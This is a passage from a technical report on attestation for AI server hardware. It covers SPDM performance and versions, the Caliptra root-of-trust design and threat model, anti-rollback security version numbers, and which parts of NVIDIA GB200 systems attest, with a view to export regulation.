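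The team then built a virtual disk that encrypted all its traffic in an SPDM session and compared it with an ordinary one.

| Test | Without SPDM | With SPDM |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential reading | 2,020 MB/s | 28 MB/s |
| Sequential writing | 115 MB/s | 23 MB/s |
| Random reads | 20,200 per second | 5,060 per second |
| Reads in a random mix of reads and writes | 23.2 per second | 22.9 per second |
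| Starting the operating system | 3.48 s | 3.55 s |

The large losses came from encrypting and decrypting every transfer in software. A server that only authenticates its drives would avoid them, and dedicated encryption hardware should reduce them a lot. The difference in start-up time is too small to mean much on its own, since the standard deviation was about one second over 15 starts. But it is consistent with the message timings, which Alves and colleagues put at about 50 milliseconds for a typical setup.

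In 2026, De Freitas and colleagues, an overlapping team, modified UEFI firmware, the code that starts the main processor, to authenticate each PCIe and USB device it finds and initialise only those that pass. The whole system, including the devices, again ran in QEMU.

They tested four scenarios. With valid firmware and certificates, the system started normally. It halted when they changed the system firmware without updating the expected hash, and when they signed the hash with an unrecognised key. In the last scenario, they altered the certificate that the firmware expected from devices. The firmware then rejected every device, including the drive, so Linux couldn't start.

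To measure how much processor work SPDM adds to startup, de Freitas and colleagues started the system 10,000 times with SPDM and 10,000 times without it, and counted instructions and cycles up to the login prompt. After they removed outliers, SPDM raised the average from 10.2 to 11.5 billion instructions (13%) and from 12.4 to 13.4 billion cycles (8%). At the host processor's highest clock speed, the extra cycles take about 0.3 seconds, which is negligible for a server that restarts every few weeks.

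The refusal test is weaker evidence. All the emulated devices shared one certificate, so the firmware never had to distinguish a bad device from good ones, and any device could have answered for any other. No scenario included a device with a valid certificate and altered firmware. The refusal also applied only while the system firmware was in control. Linux could initialise a refused device afterwards, a case de Freitas and colleagues left out of scope.

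### From version 1.0 to 1.4

The dates below come from DMTF's list of published versions.

| Version | Published | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2019 | Authentication and measurements |
| 1.1 | August 2020 | Secure sessions, pre-shared keys and mutual authentication |
| 1.2 | December 2021 | Requests for new certificates, and transfer of long messages in pieces |
| 1.3 | June 2023 | Event notifications, several keys per component, and logs for hash-extended measurements |
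| 1.4 | May 2025 | Post-quantum algorithms |

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a component's private key from the public key in its certificate, if the key uses elliptic curves or RSA. Version 1.4 therefore adds algorithms that researchers expect to resist this attack: ML-KEM for setting up sessions, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The new signatures are much longer (4,627 bytes for the strongest form of ML-DSA, compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve signature), so the option to send long messages in pieces matters more. A chip also needs a post-quantum key certified by its manufacturer, so the new version alone does not protect older chips.

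Software support for new SPDM versions has come with some delay. The July 2025 release of DMTF's reference code covered SPDM only up to 1.3, while the current feature list of DMTF's *libspdm* includes 1.4.0. The specification has also grown, from almost 200 pages in version 1.2.1 to almost 250 in version 1.3.0, according to Francis. Francis also notes that the operating system has to treat every message from an unverified device as possibly malicious.

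SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC 25706, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*. It contains version 1.3.1, so a contract or law that cites the standard does not require post-quantum support. Its algorithms include some from China's national standards, such as the SM3 hash, so component makers can conform using either Chinese or Western cryptography.

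DMTF has continued to revise older versions of SPDM, and published 1.3.3 and 1.2.4 in December 2025. On the same day it released version 2.0.0 of the companion specification for session messages, according to DMTF's *All Published Versions of dsp0277*. The next main version of SPDM would be 1.5.

### Giving a component its owner's identity

A possible addition to SPDM 1.5 concerns owner-issued identities. Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD are due to present the work on 15 October 2026, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026), the open-source hardware group that develops Caliptra.

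The underlying draft comes from the Open Compute Project, which publishes open designs for data-centre hardware. An operator with components from many manufacturers has to trust a different root key for each manufacturer. If the operator certifies every component itself, its verifiers need only one root key. If someone later steals a manufacturer's signing key, the theft also does less harm, because the operator relied on that key only when it enrolled the component.

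SPDM already has a message, GET_CSR, with which an owner asks a component for a certificate signing request. Only the new key signs this request, which shows that someone holds the key but not that it is inside the component. An attacker on the management network could submit a key from a laptop. The draft replaces this with a signed envelope, and enrolment would go roughly as follows:

1. The owner attests the component with the manufacturer's certificate chain.
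2. It asks which key pairs the component has, and which slots belong to the manufacturer, the owner and the tenant. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, these are slots 0, 2 and 3.
3. It chooses a key pair and sends a nonce.
4. The component returns the signing request and the nonce in an envelope, which a key that already has a certificate signs.
5. The owner's CA checks the envelope and issues a certificate, and the owner installs it in its own slot.

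In step 3, the owner can choose Caliptra's LDevID key, which depends on the UDS and on random values that the owner can add on delivery, so someone who copied the UDS earlier in the supply chain still can't derive the key. If the owner chooses a key that also depends on the firmware, a firmware update disables the certificate. Restoring the old firmware makes the certificate work again, so the owner needs a separate way to revoke it permanently.

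The draft also allows several parties, such as a data-centre operator and a tenant, to have certificates in the same component. A regulator that enrolled chips before export could in principle have a slot too, but the regulator would still depend on the owner to pass on its challenges. For now the draft's messages are vendor-defined extensions, and as of January 2026 it still lacked the parts on finding a component's keys and installing certificates.

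### What the standard leaves open

A component can conform to SPDM and still prove very little about its identity or firmware. According to Alves and colleagues, version 1.1 requires only three message pairs, for versions, capabilities and algorithms. Certificates, challenges and measurements are optional, and a component that supports measurements may report them unsigned.

The protocol also does not specify how much a measurement has to cover. One network card might hash its entire firmware image and another only the bootloader, and both could label the result as mutable firmware. ISO/IEC says the specification provides information for enforcing security policy but does not make individual policy decisions. An export rule that required only "SPDM support" would therefore accept a component without any measurements. To be useful, the rule would have to name the required messages and measurement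 blocks, and the code that each hash must cover.

Other specifications fill some of these gaps. OpenPRoT's *SPDM* requires version 1.2 or later of the protocol and compliance with the Open Compute Project's attestation rules. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* sets requirements for certificate chains and slots. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* builds on that binding and defines a signed format for the evidence.

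Reference values have to come from outside the exchange, normally from the manufacturer, since few others have both the firmware images and the details of how the chip hashes them. OpenPRoT reads these values in CoRIM, a common file format for them, but manufacturers may still not publish them. Without a reference value, a verifier can detect that a hash has changed since an earlier check, but it can't tell whether the original firmware was genuine.

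## The Caliptra design: a shared root of trust inside the chip

DICE and SPDM leave each chip designer to build the hardware that protects the device secret and signs the evidence. Caliptra is a ready-made design for that hardware. It consists of a small processor with its own memory and cryptographic circuits, and a designer places it inside a larger chip such as a GPU, CPU or SSD controller. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and made it public in October 2022. It joined the CHIPS Alliance two months later (CHIPS Alliance, 2022).

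### Why four competitors share a design

The Open Compute Project gives inconsistency among the roots of trust built into chips as the main reason for Caliptra. Their security properties differed, and server designers supplemented them with a separate root of trust on the motherboard. Confidential computing, in which hardware protects a customer's data even from the cloud operator, then required each chip to prove that it was trustworthy. The project's slides for the chip design conference Hot Chips (2023) call the variety of designs a "massive drain" on operations.

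The slides also give transparency as a reason. They compare Caliptra to a door that records what enters a room, whatever the room contains. Outsiders can inspect Caliptra, which does the measuring, while the rest of the chip stays secret. This helps explain why competitors can share the design.

Caliptra's specification, circuit description (the code from which engineers produce the physical circuit), boot code and firmware are all open. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, and the project intends chip makers to use it unchanged. The specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024), which reached version 2.0 in July 2025, does not cover foundry work, physical countermeasures, analogue circuits, testing after manufacture or certification. Caliptra's certificates describe firmware and settings but not the circuit, so a buyer who reads the design still has to trust the chip maker that the silicon matches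 it.

Openness makes outside review easier, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) describes an audit of version 0.9 that the firm did for Microsoft that year. Anyone can contribute code after signing an agreement. According to CHIPS Alliance's slide deck *Caliptra*, a committee of the four founders decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and controls the trademark. If each founder has one vote, a government that wanted a new feature in the shared design would need three of them to agree.

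Caliptra's size and startup time are unlikely to be obstacles. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern manufacturing process, while an AI chip can measure several hundred square millimetres. It starts and generates its certificates in less than 200 milliseconds.

### From reset to the first signature

The original way to use Caliptra, now called passive mode, works roughly as follows in the specification text, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*:

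1. The power-on circuit releases Caliptra and the chip's own boot processor from reset, ahead of most other parts.
2. Caliptra's hardware reads an encrypted seed from the chip's fuses, which can store a value only once. It decrypts the seed to obtain the UDS, derives the first secret from it and clears the UDS.
3. Caliptra's boot ROM derives the identity keys and signals that it is ready for firmware.
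4. The chip's boot processor passes Caliptra its firmware. The ROM checks a signature from the manufacturer and one from the owner, hashes the firmware and starts it.
5. The rest of the chip starts in stages. Each stage hashes the next one and deposits the hash in Caliptra before running it.
6. Caliptra's firmware signs evidence about these measurements on request.

Some chips have to run other code before step 4. The ROM can hold up to eight measurements of such code. If a chip needs more than eight, it must turn off attestation until the next full restart, because the evidence would be incomplete.

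Caliptra's own firmware has two parts, a small first stage and the runtime firmware that answers requests. Each has its own key in the DICE chain:

| Key | What it depends on | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The UDS | The manufacturer's CA |
| LDevID | The UDS and random values that the owner can add | The IDevID key |
| First-stage alias key | The LDevID secret, the first-stage firmware, the debug state and the owner's public key | The LDevID key |
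| Runtime alias key | The first-stage secret and the runtime firmware | The first-stage alias key |
| DPE keys | The runtime secret and the measurements that Caliptra holds | The runtime alias key |

Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware without a restart, but not its first stage. Replacing the first stage would require a new certificate, which would need the LDevID key, and keeping that key available after start-up would be a security risk.

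Firmware updates without a restart create another problem for a verifier. If one chip goes directly from firmware A to C, while another runs a flawed version B in between, both end up reporting C. Caliptra therefore keeps one record of the current firmware and a second, cumulative record of everything it has run since the last full restart. The cumulative record is a hash-extended measurement, like those in SPDM, so a verifier with the log of updates can tell which chip ran B.

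### The key vault and the obfuscation key

Caliptra keeps its keys in a hardware key vault and gives its firmware only handles that refer to them, so a bug in the firmware should not reveal a key. The vault can also restrict a key to one purpose, such as signing.

DICE requires a chip in debug mode to lose its normal keys. Caliptra's hardware does this by replacing the secrets with known values. By default, the UDS becomes all ones, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*. The chip needs a full restart to recover its identity.

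The seed in the fuses is encrypted so that someone who only reads the fuses doesn't learn the UDS. The obfuscation key, which decrypts the seed, is part of the chip's hardware and can be the same for a whole class of chips. But CHIPS Alliance prefers a key unique to each chip, which a circuit called a physically unclonable function derives from tiny manufacturing differences.

CHIPS Alliance advises designers to assume that any key shared through the circuit design has low value, and none within "a number of quarters". An attacker can open one chip to get the shared key, and the loss of that chip is unlikely to raise an alarm. After that, only the physical protection of the fuses keeps the UDS of every other chip in the class secret. A buyer who knows only that a chip contains Caliptra doesn't know which kind of obfuscation key it has.

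### Passive mode, subsystem mode and enforcement

In passive mode, Caliptra enforces signatures only on its own firmware. For the rest of the chip, it records the hashes it receives and doesn't block anything. The chip may have a separate secure boot mechanism, but Caliptra isn't involved in it.

As with any DPE, a compromised boot stage can record a false hash for the next stage. The project's threat list includes a chip that sends Caliptra manipulated measurements, but the remedy column for that threat is blank.

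Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip. The subsystem includes a second small processor, the manufacturer control unit (MCU), that runs firmware specific to the chip. At start-up, the server's BMC or a similar part sends Caliptra its firmware, then a manifest (a signed list of the chip's other firmware and the expected hashes), and then the MCU's firmware. Caliptra writes the MCU's firmware into memory that the MCU can't yet access, hashes it, and lets the MCU run it only if the hash matches the manifest.

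The MCU then fetches the remaining firmware and requests Caliptra's authorisation for each piece. Caliptra sets a signal when it approves a piece, but the circuits that should block execution until then are outside the standard design, so enforcement again depends on the chip maker.

Subsystem mode gives whoever signs the manifest control over what the chip runs. The signing keys belong to the manufacturer and the owner, so a regulator gains little from this control unless the manufacturer cooperates. Measurements are useful to more parties because anyone who trusts the manufacturer's certificate can check them.

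### Signing for an SPDM responder elsewhere on the chip

Caliptra doesn't have to answer SPDM requests itself. In passive mode the responder can run on one of the chip's application processors, and in subsystem mode on the MCU. Suppose a BMC challenges a GPU built this way:

1. The BMC sends its nonce to the responder.
2. The responder assembles the transcript and asks Caliptra's DPE to sign its hash.
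3. The DPE signs with a key whose certificate contains the measurements that Caliptra holds.
4. The responder returns the signature and the certificate chain to the BMC.

The DPE lets the responder use a key only if the measurements in the key's certificate match the current state. The nonce therefore also shows that the certificate is up to date with Caliptra's records.

However, the responder is ordinary firmware, so it can put false values in an SPDM measurement block and have the DPE sign the hash of that message. It can't change the contents of the certificate from Caliptra, so a verifier should compare the measurement block with the certificate and rely on the certificate if they disagree.

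### Field entropy and changes of owner

On delivery, an owner can add random values, known in Caliptra as field entropy, to protect the LDevID key from anyone who copied the UDS earlier. The chip has two 16-byte fuse slots for these values. After the next reset, the chip has a new LDevID key. The owner registers this key and from then on accepts only certificates that descend from it.

The method is weakest at the first registration. Someone who has stolen the UDS could sign a false LDevID with the genuine IDevID key, so the owner needs another way to confirm that it is talking to the real chip, such as a direct connection in a controlled room. The method also fails if someone later reads the field entropy from the fuses. It does little for second-hand buyers, who may find both slots full.

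Both identities have drawbacks for a regulator. The IDevID never changes, but anyone with the UDS can use it. The LDevID is safer if the regulator controlled its registration, but the owner can replace it by filling an empty slot. The regulator could prevent this by filling both slots before export, but the buyer would then lose the protection that replacing the LDevID provides. Future versions may make identities even less permanent. According to CHIPS Alliance, two Microsoft engineers are due to present a way for chips to refresh their certificate chains repeatedly without a large store of fuses on 15 October 2026.

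A change of owner also affects the firmware signatures. Caliptra reads the owner's public key from the firmware image at each full start. If the chip maker has provided fuses for a hash of this key and the owner has set them, Caliptra accepts only firmware with that owner's signature. Otherwise, a new owner can sign the manufacturer's firmware with its own key. In both cases, the first-stage certificate contains a hash of the owner's key, so a remote verifier can detect a new key. This could help a regulator notice a resale, though a seller can hide the sale by giving the buyer the old signing key.

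### What the threat model includes

A threat model specifies which attacks a design is supposed to withstand. Caliptra's is unusually detailed:

| Attack | Status |
|---|---|
| Measuring or applying electrical signals, electromagnetic radiation or heat from outside the package | In scope |
| Listening to the sounds that the chip makes | In scope |
| Using debug ports, registers and software interfaces | In scope |
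| Timing secret operations, and practical attacks on the cryptography | In scope |
| Removing the package lid or the layers of the chip | Out of scope |
| Weak security procedures at the factory | Out of scope |

For the most valuable secrets, the designers assume that a software attacker controls all the changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own firmware. For physical attacks, the specification strongly recommends but does not require countermeasures against fault injection, which disturbs a chip to make it skip a check, and against power and electromagnetic analysis.

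The specification is less consistent about opened chips. It excludes attacks that remove the package, but its table of assets lists analysis of the fuses as a threat to the UDS seed and to field entropy, with shielding as the remedy. Elsewhere it requires the fuses to be protected well enough that an attacker has to destroy the chip to read them. The project is probably asking chip makers for this protection without claiming that it works. It leaves the physical design, including the shielding, to them.

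The specification also tells chip makers to consider whether factory equipment could give several chips the same UDS, or replace a chip's certificate request with an attacker's. Version 1.0 does not fully prevent such a replacement. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the request and lets Caliptra generate the UDS itself, so factory equipment no longer has to supply it. The manufacturer's CA is still outside the design.

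### When the adversary owns the chip

The specification's discussion of physical attacks focuses on the supply chain. Its worst case is an attacker who extracts a secret without damaging the chip and later impersonates the chip. A cloud company would probably notice if a chip arrived dead or went missing, but this doesn't help when the chip's owner is the adversary, because the owner doesn't need to hide the damage from anyone.

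Forcing the owner to destroy a chip to extract its key still provides some protection. Suppose a regulator expects responses from 1,000 chip identities at a declared site, and the owner wants to move 100 of the chips elsewhere. Destroying 100 chips to copy their identities would gain the owner nothing, because it would lose a working chip for each identity it copied. The owner would need a way to extract the keys that leaves the chips intact.

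Failed chips are an exception, since the owner loses nothing by destroying them. The owner could report a relocated chip as broken and use a key extracted from a chip that really broke to make that chip appear to be working. A regulator could guard against this by collecting failed chips. It would also have to check whether the same key is being used in several places, because a verifier that accepts any genuine chip could accept one stolen key many times.

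Attacks that leave the package closed are in scope. According to the specification, Caliptra is such a small part of a large chip that only extremely resourceful attackers could pick out its signals from the rest, but a government-backed owner may well be that resourceful. For keys in use, the attacker in the asset table is also only "proficient", meaning able to inject faults and measure signals, rather than "expert", meaning able to open chips as well. Caliptra's threat model therefore supports trusting a chip against remote intruders and many physical attackers, but it can't establish that a well-resourced owner couldn't extract the keys.

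### Versions 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1

| | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Specification, March 2024 | Specification, July 2025 | Circuit design, October 2025 |
| Modes | Passive | Passive and subsystem | Passive and subsystem |
| Signatures it can check on firmware | Elliptic-curve, with optional hash-based LMS signatures | Adds ML-DSA as an alternative to LMS | As in 2.0 |
| Signatures on its own certificates | Elliptic-curve | Elliptic-curve and ML-DSA | As in 2.0 |
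| Key exchange | No hardware support | Elliptic-curve | Adds ML-KEM |
| Recovery of damaged firmware | Left to other parts | Firmware sent by the BMC at start-up | As in 2.0 |
| Keys for encrypted drives | Not included | Not included | L.O.C.K. |

LMS resists quantum computers, so a chip with version 1.0 can protect itself against forged firmware signatures. But it can't sign its own evidence with a post-quantum key, and new firmware won't fix this. The project's home page, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, pairs the 2.0 firmware only with 2.0 hardware. The limit matters if a regulator wants to rely on the same chips for many years.

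L.O.C.K. manages the encryption keys inside self-encrypting drives and lets a drive provide signed evidence that it has erased its data. Microsoft developed it with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). L.O.C.K. has little direct relevance to checking AI chips, but it gives drive makers a reason to adopt Caliptra.

The design has grown with these features. The boot ROM went from 48 KiB in CHIPS Alliance's version 1.0 to 96 KiB in 2.1, and the full 2.1 subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), attributes about 62% of them to cryptography and key storage. Caliptra 1.0 could only respond to requests from the rest of the chip, while 2.0 can also start its own memory transfers. Subsystem mode needs this ability, but it gives auditors more to check. The 2.1 specification text is unfinished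 and includes a note that the list of fuses needs updating.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

The clearest statement from a manufacturer comes from Axiado, which offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit family. These are server management chips, not AI chips. Axiado also demonstrated its implementation with SPDM on servers with AMD's Genoa and Turin processors, but Caliptra was in Axiado's chip, so the demonstration is not evidence that the AMD processors contain it. It is also unclear from the product offering how many customers have bought the Caliptra option.

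Some companies plan to use Caliptra in larger chips. The 2.0 specification calls it a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning the companies have committed to including it in a future generation. The specification names no products or dates, and that passage doesn't mention NVIDIA. NVIDIA's role as a founder makes it plausible that its GPUs will use Caliptra, but doesn't establish that any current GPU does.

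Other claims of adoption are weaker. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, which drew on conversations with engineers at the 2022 launch, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require the design in all compute, networking, memory and storage controller chips for their data centres. Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" in October 2025 but named no chip. Neither the project's home page nor its session list from August 2026 identifies a shipping product. By contrast, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that OpenTitan, a different open root of trust, was shipping in Chromebooks, and named Nuvoton as its manufacturer.

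These documents do not establish which shipping chips contain Caliptra, and the lack of a mention is not evidence that none do. Someone who has a chip can look for direct evidence in its certificates, if it provides Caliptra's certificate chain over SPDM. The specification gives these certificates names such as "Caliptra 1.0 LDevID", so the chip's owner can read the name and check that the signatures lead to the manufacturer.

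## Rules against firmware rollback: security version numbers and fuses

On its own, secure boot accepts an old firmware release with a known flaw, because the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid. In a rollback attack, an attacker who can write to a chip's firmware storage puts the old release back, restarts the chip and exploits the flaw.

The manufacturer could revoke the key that signed the old release, but that would block every good release signed with the same key. According to CHIPS Alliance, a Caliptra image can also list at most four of the manufacturer's elliptic-curve keys, so revoking one key per flaw would leave the manufacturer with only one after three flaws.

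### Release numbers and security version numbers

The usual remedy is the SVN. A release number goes up with every release, while the manufacturer raises the SVN only when a release fixes a security flaw. Caliptra's firmware images have a separate field for each. In an invented example:

| Release | Change | SVN |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | First release | 3 |
| 21 | Adds a feature | 3 |
| 22 | Fixes a security flaw | 4 |
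| 23 | Fixes a second security flaw | 5 |

An owner can go back from release 21 to release 20 without reopening a flaw the manufacturer has fixed. CHIPS Alliance considers being able to return to an earlier release critical for the largest cloud companies. The manufacturer's signature covers the SVN, so an attacker can't relabel release 20 as SVN 5.

### A counter that only rises

The chip keeps a minimum security version number (SVN) in its fuses. At start-up, the boot code refuses to run any image whose SVN is below this minimum, even if the image's signature is valid.

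A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. An ordinary binary number would not work, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean restoring two blown bits. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* requires an encoding in which each increment only blows another bit. A power cut during the write can't lower the value, and the chip completes the write at the next start. The specification also recommends storing three copies of each bit and counting the bit as 1 if any copy reads 1, because a fuse is much more likely to fail as a 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself.

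With this encoding, the number of bits limits the number of increments. Caliptra 2.1 has these fields:

| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware SVN | 128 bits | Minimum for Caliptra's own firmware |
| Manifest SVN | 128 bits | Minimum for the signed list of the chip's other firmware |
| Manifest maximum SVN | 8 bits | Upper limit for the SVN of that list |
| First-stage SVN | 32 bits | No longer in use |
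| Component SVN (optional) | 32 bits each | Minimum for one component, or for several that share a field |
| Anti-rollback disable | 1 bit | Switches the check off |

CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra's internal counters to reach at least 64 and expects manufacturers to increment them sparingly. At four increments a year, a counter that reaches 64 would last 16 years. A 32-bit component field has room for only ten increments if it stores three copies of each bit. The sample configuration allows eight increments, which would last two years at the same rate.

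A chip that runs out of fuse bits still enforces its highest minimum SVN, but it can't raise that minimum to block later releases. For components with their own field, the format also rejects an SVN above the range of the fuses. Later fixes would have to share the top number, and a verifier would need the firmware hashes to distinguish them.

### What boots at each minimum

| Minimum in the fuses | Releases 20 and 21 (SVN 3) | Release 22 (SVN 4) | Release 23 (SVN 5) |
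|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Boot | Boots | Boots |
| 4 | Refused | Boots | Boots |
| 5 | Refused | Refused | Boots |

Suppose the chip runs release 23 but the operator delays the fuse update, leaving the minimum at 3. If release 23 crashes under some workload, the operator can return to release 22, but an intruder can also restart the chip with release 20. As a compromise, the operator could set the minimum to 4, which keeps release 22 as a fallback but still lets an intruder load a release with the second flaw.

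Caliptra's subsystem mode allows this compromise for only some firmware. For individual components, a signed table gives the current SVN and a separate, possibly lower, minimum. For Caliptra's own firmware and the manifest, the minimum follows the SVN of the image, so once a chip has authenticated an image with SVN 5 and blown the fuses, it can't go back to SVN 4.

Only the boot ROM blows these fuses. It does so before any changeable firmware runs, and only when a signed image specifies it. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled the running firmware could raise the minimum security version number above that of every existing release and leave the chip unable to start.

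### Refusing old firmware or reporting it

A device can also boot old firmware rather than refuse it, and let a verifier decide whether to accept it. The verifier can read the SVN in a DICE certificate or an SPDM measurement block. After a rollback, the certificate is the better source, because the flawed firmware may fill in the measurement block itself.

Caliptra's first-stage certificate contains both the firmware's SVN and the minimum SVN set in the fuses. If the firmware is at 5 and the fuses are at 3, the chip is up to date but could still start older firmware with an SVN of 3 or 4, such as release 20. A verifier that checks only the firmware's SVN would miss this.

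Refusing to run old firmware blocks the flawed code even when nobody is checking the chip. Reporting the SVN instead lets the operator undo a bad update and lets each verifier set its own minimum. For example, a bank that rents the server might demand SVN 5 while the operator accepts SVN 3 on a test machine. But reporting protects only those who ask for the evidence and act on it. An operator can combine the two by relying on reports for the first few weeks of a release and blowing the fuses once the release has proved stable.

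A verifier also has to consider the disable bit, which turns off Caliptra's rollback check. CHIPS Alliance lets platform makers turn off the check if, for example, a separate root of trust on the motherboard handles rollback, but its anti-rollback specification forbids setting the bit on production devices. The first-stage certificate includes the bit only in a hash of several settings, so a verifier needs the expected hash to detect a change.

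### The lowest SVN since the last full restart

Suppose a chip's minimum SVN is still 3. Someone starts it with release 23, switches to release 21 without a full restart, and then returns to release 23. The chip now reports SVN 5, but an attacker could have exploited release 21 while it was running and altered the measurements that Caliptra holds in memory for the rest of the chip.

A verifier that has the log of updates would detect the switch from Caliptra's cumulative record. The ROM also records the lowest SVN that has run since the last full restart, which is 3 here. This is a single number, and the ROM can act on it without a verifier by withholding keys.

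### Keys that depend on the version

Caliptra derives a separate secret key for each SVN, in what CHIPS Alliance calls a key ladder. If F is a one-way function and Kₙ is the key for SVN n, then:

K₄ = F(K₅)

K₃ = F(K₄)

The ROM starts at the top of the ladder with a secret derived from the chip's LDevID secret. It applies F once for each step down to the SVN of the firmware it is booting, and gives the firmware access only to the resulting key. If the highest possible SVN is 128, reaching SVN 5 takes 123 steps and reaching SVN 3 takes 125.

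Release 23 can apply F twice more to get K₃ and decrypt data that release 21 saved, so an update doesn't make stored data unreadable. Release 21 can't get K₅, because it would have to reverse F. If it could, an attacker could roll the chip back and use the old flaw to read everything that the corrected firmware had protected.

In the example with the switch from release 23 to release 21 and back, the ROM moves the ladder down to K₃ and leaves it there, so release 23 can't use K₅ again until a full restart. K₃ is the same for releases 20 and 21, whereas the CDIs in DICE change with every new firmware image.

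AMD already uses version-dependent keys for attestation in its server processors. The *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a signing key that is unique to one chip running one combination of firmware versions. AMD calls the SVN the security patch level. The certificates for its Milan and Genoa processors list four of these levels, including the bootloader's and the microcode's, and the certificates for Turin list five.

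According to enclaive's *amd sev pki*, documentation from a confidential-computing software vendor, the chip can compute the key for its current firmware version or any earlier one. Rolled-back firmware therefore shouldn't be able to sign as a newer version, even if an attacker controls it completely.

Version-dependent keys also let verifiers trust a chip again after a flaw. Suppose firmware at level 3 leaks its attestation key. An attacker can then sign as level 3 or derive the keys for levels 1 and 2, but can't compute the key for level 4. AMD releases corrected firmware at level 4, the chip signs with its new key, and verifiers stop accepting level 3. An update doesn't help if the flaw exposes the secret at the top of the chain, just as it doesn't help if the UDS is stolen.

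AMD usually announces new levels before it releases the firmware, and customers can download the certificates in advance so the update doesn't wait for them. To certify a key that a chip has never used, AMD must calculate the key's public half. It therefore probably keeps secret material for each chip, whereas a DICE factory is supposed to keep no copy of the UDS. A verifier that relies on AMD's scheme must trust AMD to protect both that material and its certificate-signing keys.

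### Failed updates, spare parts and owners who never update

If release 23 corrupts data and the chip has already raised its minimum to 5, the operator has to wait for another release with SVN 5 or higher. The manufacturer could re-sign release 22's code with the higher number, but that would bring back the second flaw. If a release sets the minimum too high by mistake, the change is permanent, and every later release needs an SVN at least that high.

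Spare parts create more routine work. A network card that has spent a year in a warehouse may still have release 20 and a minimum of 3. It starts normally, but a verifier that requires SVN 5 rejects it, so the operator needs somewhere to update new parts before they join the cluster. A used chip can have the opposite problem, because CHIPS Alliance specifies that a change of owner doesn't reset the minimum. If the chip's minimum is 5, it won't start with the new owner's standard image at SVN 4.

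Fuses do not force an owner to update firmware. In Caliptra's subsystem mode, the minimum rises only when the chip receives a signed image that calls for it, so a chip that stays on release 20 keeps its minimum of 3 indefinitely. The specification's threat model covers attackers who install older firmware, but not owners who decline updates. An owner might prefer release 20 if its flaw can be used to bypass a restriction on the chip.

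### Who decides when an SVN rises

The manufacturer chooses the SVN when it signs a release, and the owner decides when to install it. For AMD's processors, *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes two host commands that give the operator further choices. One commits the installed firmware and prevents a rollback, and the other sets the version that appears in attestation reports. Since the chip can't compute keys for newer versions, the operator should be able to understate the version but not overstate it.

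A regulator controls none of these steps unless the law gives it that power. As a verifier, it can set its own minimum SVN and treat any chip below it as non-compliant, but this works only if the manufacturer raises the SVN for the flaws that matter to the regulator. Manufacturers have reasons not to, because each increase can use up a fuse bit, stops customers from returning to earlier firmware and signals that earlier releases were flawed. A manufacturer also might not count it as a security flaw if a bug lets an owner evade a location check, since the bug doesn't endanger the owner. If the manufacturer fixes such a bug without raising the SVN, the regulator has to compare firmware hashes instead.

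An export rule could therefore require manufacturers to raise the SVN when they fix specified kinds of flaws, and require owners to install the new release by a deadline. The regulator could check the minimum SVN in the fuses before a chip leaves the country. If the boot check works, the buyer can't run firmware with an SVN below that minimum. A buyer with a laboratory could try to defeat the check by disturbing the chip while it compares the firmware's SVN with the minimum. CHIPS Alliance lists such fault injection among the threats to the version fuses.

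## Survey of deployed AI servers: which parts attest and which do not

A verifier can enforce a minimum SVN only on parts that report one, and the standards largely let the manufacturer decide which parts do. NVIDIA's choices for the GB200 NVL, a rack-scale system, are one example. The system's GPUs sit in compute trays and exchange data through separate switch trays. Each switch tray is a small server with its own CPU, BMC and operating system.

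The table draws on NVIDIA's documents on the switch tray and its network products, an independent study of the H100 GPU, and documentation for AMD's and Intel's processors. "Not documented" means that NVIDIA's list of attesting parts for the tray does not include the part. The table omits some parts, such as the PCIe switches and retimers in other servers, which may or may not attest, depending on the model.

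| Part | Identity key | SPDM version | What the evidence covers | Who can request it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU (H100) | In the chip | Uses SPDM, version not stated | Firmware and configuration, in 64 records | Software on the same server, through NVIDIA's driver |
| AMD or Intel CPU | In the chip | Uses its own report format | A protected virtual machine and the CPU's firmware level | Software in that virtual machine |
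| ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards | Yes, and in the chip on ConnectX-9 | 1.1 | Boot code, other firmware and settings | A management controller such as the BMC |
| BlueField-3 DPU | In the chip, with a separate security chip for the DPU's own BMC | 1.1 | Firmware of its processors, network part and BMC | An administrator, through the DPU's BMC |
| NVLink6 switch chip (newer systems) | Probably in the chip | 1.1 | Firmware, settings, SVNs and debug status | A management controller |
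| GB200 switch tray: NVSwitch chips | In a separate security chip | 1.1 | Firmware image | An administrator, through the BMC or the operating system |
| GB200 switch tray: BMC | In a separate security chip | 1.1 | Firmware image | As above |
| GB200 switch tray: FPGA | In a separate security chip | 1.1 | Configuration image | As above |
| GB200 switch tray: CPU | One in a separate security chip, one in a TPM | 1.1 for the first, TPM format for the second | UEFI firmware, bootloaders and some settings | As above for the UEFI firmware, only the operating system for the rest |
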